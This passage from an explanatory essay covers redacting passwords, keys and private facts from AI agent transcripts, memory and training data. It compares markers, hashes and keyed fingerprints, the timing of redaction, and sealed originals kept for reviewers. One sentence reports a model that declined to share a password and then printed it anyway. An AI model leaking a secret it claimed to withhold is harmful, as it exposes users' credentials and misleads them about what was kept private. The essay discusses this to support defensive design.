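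A second detector with the same rates would leave only 50 secrets if its mistakes were independent of the first's, and it would roughly double the number of damaged transcripts. But different detectors tend to miss the same secrets, such as passwords without a label or fixed format, so the real gain would be smaller. The remaining secrets are also likely to be more harmful than average, because detectors find API keys more easily than private facts, which nobody can revoke.

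A transcript often contains the same secret several times. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each of three copies, it finds all three only 86% of the time. Once the software finds a password in the tool output, it should search the rest of the transcript for the same string. Missed copies matter for training too, because a model most easily memorized codes that a filter had removed from the input but left in the reply.

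An exact search won't find a secret split into pieces. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in synthetic agent sessions and split 200 of them. Replacing each detected credential separately left all 200 recoverable. When their system, SlotGuard, also recorded how pieces of text in a session were related, none of the 852 leaked. However, SlotGuard follows only simple links such as keywords and patterns, and the researchers wrote the test sessions themselves.

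### Markers, hashes and keyed fingerprints

Deleting a secret reveals the least about it but can make the text hard to understand. If the filter deletes the password from "change Tern-4471-quay today", the engineer can't tell what to change. A typed marker such as PASSWORD keeps that information but reveals what kind of secret was there. A numbered pseudonym such as PASSWORD_1 also shows that the log and the report contain the same password. Yashwant and colleagues recommend numbering for this reason, though their program gives a person's full name and first name different numbers, which makes one person look like two.

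An agent may need more than a marker to complete a task. SlotGuard keeps the general shape of file paths and replaces keys with random fake ones in the same format. Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 tasks with different kinds of replacement. When one generic marker replaced everything, each model completed 2.5% of the tasks. With typed markers, the models completed between 20.5% and 38.5%. With SlotGuard, they completed between 89.5% and 100%, close to their results on the original text.

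Those tasks required the models to use the paths and keys. A reviewer only has to read the transcript, so they would lose much less if a plain marker replaced them. A reviewer also can't tell a realistic fake in a stored record from a real key that the filter missed, and the next scanner will probably flag the record again.

Some systems replace a secret with its hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, always gives the same string for the same text, and can't practically be reversed. *SurrogateShield* (2026) lists hashing among the options in Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool. Suppose a record contains h, the hash of the six-digit door code 738204. A thief can still find the code by hashing 000000, 000001, and so on up to 999999 until the result equals h. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds.

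Adding random text, called a salt, before hashing doesn't help if the record also contains the salt, because the thief can add it to each guess. A hash function designed to take a tenth of a second per guess would extend the full search to about 28 hours. A plain hash does protect a random 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, but some of the secrets a filter handles may be shorter.

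A keyed fingerprint prevents this search by including a secret key K in the calculation:

fingerprint = HMAC(K, 738204),

where HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a text. A thief who has only the record can still list the million codes but can't compute the fingerprint of any of them. Guessing K is hopeless if it is a random 256-bit key. If the thief also steals K, however, the search is as quick as with a plain hash. Someone who can send unlimited guesses to the program that holds K doesn't need to steal it, so the operator has to limit and log these requests.

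The operator must also decide how widely to use each key. SlotGuard creates a new key for every session and includes the type of value in the calculation, so nobody can match a file path across sessions by its fingerprint. But this also prevents the operator from using fingerprints to find copies of a leaked password in other sessions. Using one key for all records makes that search possible but reveals which users have the same password, and the most common fingerprint may well stand for something like 123456. In both cases, a small change such as a space in "738 204" produces a different fingerprint unless the software removes spaces first.

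| In place of the secret | What a reader can still tell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what the surrounding words imply | The text may lose its meaning |
| Typed marker | The kind of secret | Two different passwords look the same |
| Numbered pseudonym | The kind of secret, and which mentions match | Any table that links numbers to secrets becomes a target |
| Realistic fake | The format | It looks like a secret that the filter missed |
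| Plain hash | Which mentions match | A thief can recover any secret with few possible values |
| Keyed fingerprint | Which mentions match under the same key | It is no safer than a plain hash if the key leaks |

### When to redact

In the invented example, the password Tern-4471-quay reached seven places. The timing of redaction determines how many of those places it could have kept the password out of. The table shows the results assuming that the detector finds the password every time.

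| Redaction takes place | Places that still contain the password |
|---|---|
| Before the model reads the log | 1: the server log |
| Before the software saves the transcript and memory | 3: also the tool output and the agent's report, in the live session |
| Before review | 5: also the stored transcript and the memory summary |
| Before training | 6: also the review ticket |

Redacting secrets at the earliest point protects the most because, as Yashwant and colleagues point out, the provider, the application's logs and its monitoring tools then all receive text with markers in place of the secrets. Xia and Park put their filter inside the agent's own software, where it can check tool output as well as the user's messages. When a local program needs the real password, the software restores it without showing it to the model.

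Running the detector on the user's own machine also matters. *SurrogateShield* notes that cloud services for finding personal data must receive the text, which exposes the data they are meant to protect. Using a language model through a provider's API to judge possible secrets has the same drawback.

Early redaction works well for credentials because the model rarely needs the actual value. But a user who asks for advice about a diagnosis needs the model to read it. As the memory experiments showed, filtering what an agent can remember also tends to make its answers worse. For facts like a diagnosis, the earliest practical point to redact may be just before the software saves the text.

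NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a filter in NemoClaw, the company's add-on for agents. The filter checks what an agent is about to write to its memory and workspace files for 14 patterns typical of secrets. If it finds one, it blocks the write and reports the matching pattern to the agent. It would probably miss the password Tern-4471-quay, because that has no recognisable format. It also couldn't recognise a secret spread over several harmless notes.

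Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, removes personal details before analysts see anything. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes the steps. A language model writes a description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations, drops small groups and summarises the rest. Another model grades how private each summary is.

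*Clio* (2024) reports that about 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information, and that its grading model was 98% accurate on a set of difficult examples. A summary of fifty conversations suits research on general trends, but a reviewer deciding about one user's account needs that user's conversation.

Secrets can be redacted as late as just before training. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes 230,935 session logs from a security-testing agent, which its developers offer to partners and customers as training data. A scan found credentials in users' prompts in 1,059 sessions (0.46%), and one GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions. The developers leave redaction to the recipients. By then, each prompt has already gone to the model's provider and the agent's own log, and often to monitoring tools.

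Redacting a secret after it is stored changes only the copy being filtered, so any summaries keep the secret, as in the deletion test by Chen and colleagues. *Every AI coding agent writes the secrets you paste*, a Reddit post by Ishannaik, describes a program that redacts secrets in coding agents' history files but keeps backups so that users can undo the changes. Until the user deletes those backups, they still contain the secrets.

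A provider that discovers a secret late should therefore remove it from the record and trace its copies. The incident numbers that a team could use for differential privacy would also let software find these copies, including reworded ones.

### Reporting a secret without repeating it

The agent in the invented example made one of the copies when it quoted the password in its warning. It could have written: "Line 212 of the backup log contains the database password in plain text. Please change the password and remove it from the log." The engineer would have known what to do, and the report, the memory note and the review ticket could all have used the same wording.

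A useful report gives the kind of secret, its location and the action needed. If the same log contains several passwords, the agent can name the account each one belongs to. Quoting the last few characters is a common way to identify a long key, but it is dangerous for a short code. Revealing the last two digits of a six-digit door code reduces the possibilities from a million to 10,000. A file name such as layoff_bob.pdf can also be sensitive, in which case the report should give the folder or a number instead.

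The location also has to remain useful. If the server deletes its log after a week, a reviewer who opens the report later can't check whether the agent was right. This hardly matters for a password, because the engineer can change it without seeing it again. If the agent reports that a file contains somebody's medical history, it could include a fingerprint of the file so that a reviewer can later confirm which version the agent read.

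Instructions alone may not reliably produce such reports. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a model that declined to share a password and then printed it while explaining something else. A filter on the agent's replies can catch this if it has a list of the session's secrets or their fingerprints. It should also check common variants, since a password with its special characters written differently would not match exactly.

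Anthropic's guide *Memory tool* describes a feature that lets Claude keep files between conversations. Anthropic tells developers that Claude will usually refuse to write sensitive information in these files. Because that refusal isn't guaranteed, developers still need to filter out sensitive information before it is stored.

Anthropic sets firmer limits for its consumer apps. According to its announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can choose to let Claude remember sensitive topics, and they see a notice each time it saves one. Even with that setting on, Claude does not store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, and it tells the user when it can't save something for this reason. The listed exclusions don't include passwords. These rules apply to memory, so they wouldn't stop an agent from quoting a password in a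 warning to its user, and the software would then save that warning in the transcript.

### The reviewers' objection and the sealed original

Reviewers sometimes need to see what the filter removed. If a classifier flags a user for handling stolen keys and the transcript shows only API_KEY_1, the reviewer can't tell whether the original text was a working key, a placeholder or a harmless commit hash. In the example of a million transcripts, the filter would have removed harmless text by mistake in about one redacted transcript in three.

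Nobody can properly measure how often text was wrongly redacted once the originals are gone. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), researchers wanted to know how often a provider had made this mistake in tutoring transcripts, but privacy rules barred them from seeing the originals. They instead had a language model judge from the context whether each marker stood for personal data, with "uncertain" as an option. Three of the researchers then checked its judgements by hand.

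A provider can meet the objection by keeping two versions for a short time. When the software saves a flagged conversation, it makes a redacted working copy and encrypts the original with a separate key. Reviewers, memory systems and training programs receive only the working copy. A reviewer who needs the original gives a reason and gets a colleague's approval, and the system records who opened which passage. When the period for appeals ends, perhaps after 30 days, the system destroys the key, which makes the original and any backups of it unreadable.

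The provider could instead encrypt only the text that the filter removed, so that a reviewer could open one marker without seeing the rest of the user's secrets. But the resulting file would contain almost nothing but secrets, and anyone who stole it and its key would not have to search for them. Encrypting whole conversations would give a thief more text to search through, but it would also put more private material at risk.

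Keeping only the redacted copy is safer against theft and court orders, but it makes each of the detector's mistakes permanent. A user who appeals may find that redaction removed the words that would have cleared them. The team that maintains the detector also loses the evidence it needs to correct false alarms. If the provider keeps a sealed original for 30 days, it can still review appeals and correct the detector during that time, but an insider with approval can read the secret, and a court can order the provider to keep the key.

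The design also doesn't protect secrets that the filter misses. Those 1,000 transcripts go to reviewers and training programs with the secret still readable, and it stays readable after the system has destroyed the keys to the originals. The working copy therefore needs its own retention limit, and reviewers need a quick way to mark a missed secret so the software can remove it from every copy.

How long the provider keeps the original should depend on the secret. Once the engineer has changed the database password, the provider can keep the sealed copy for the full appeal period. If the original contains a diagnosis and the reviewer can settle the case from the working copy, the provider has a good reason to destroy the key the same day.
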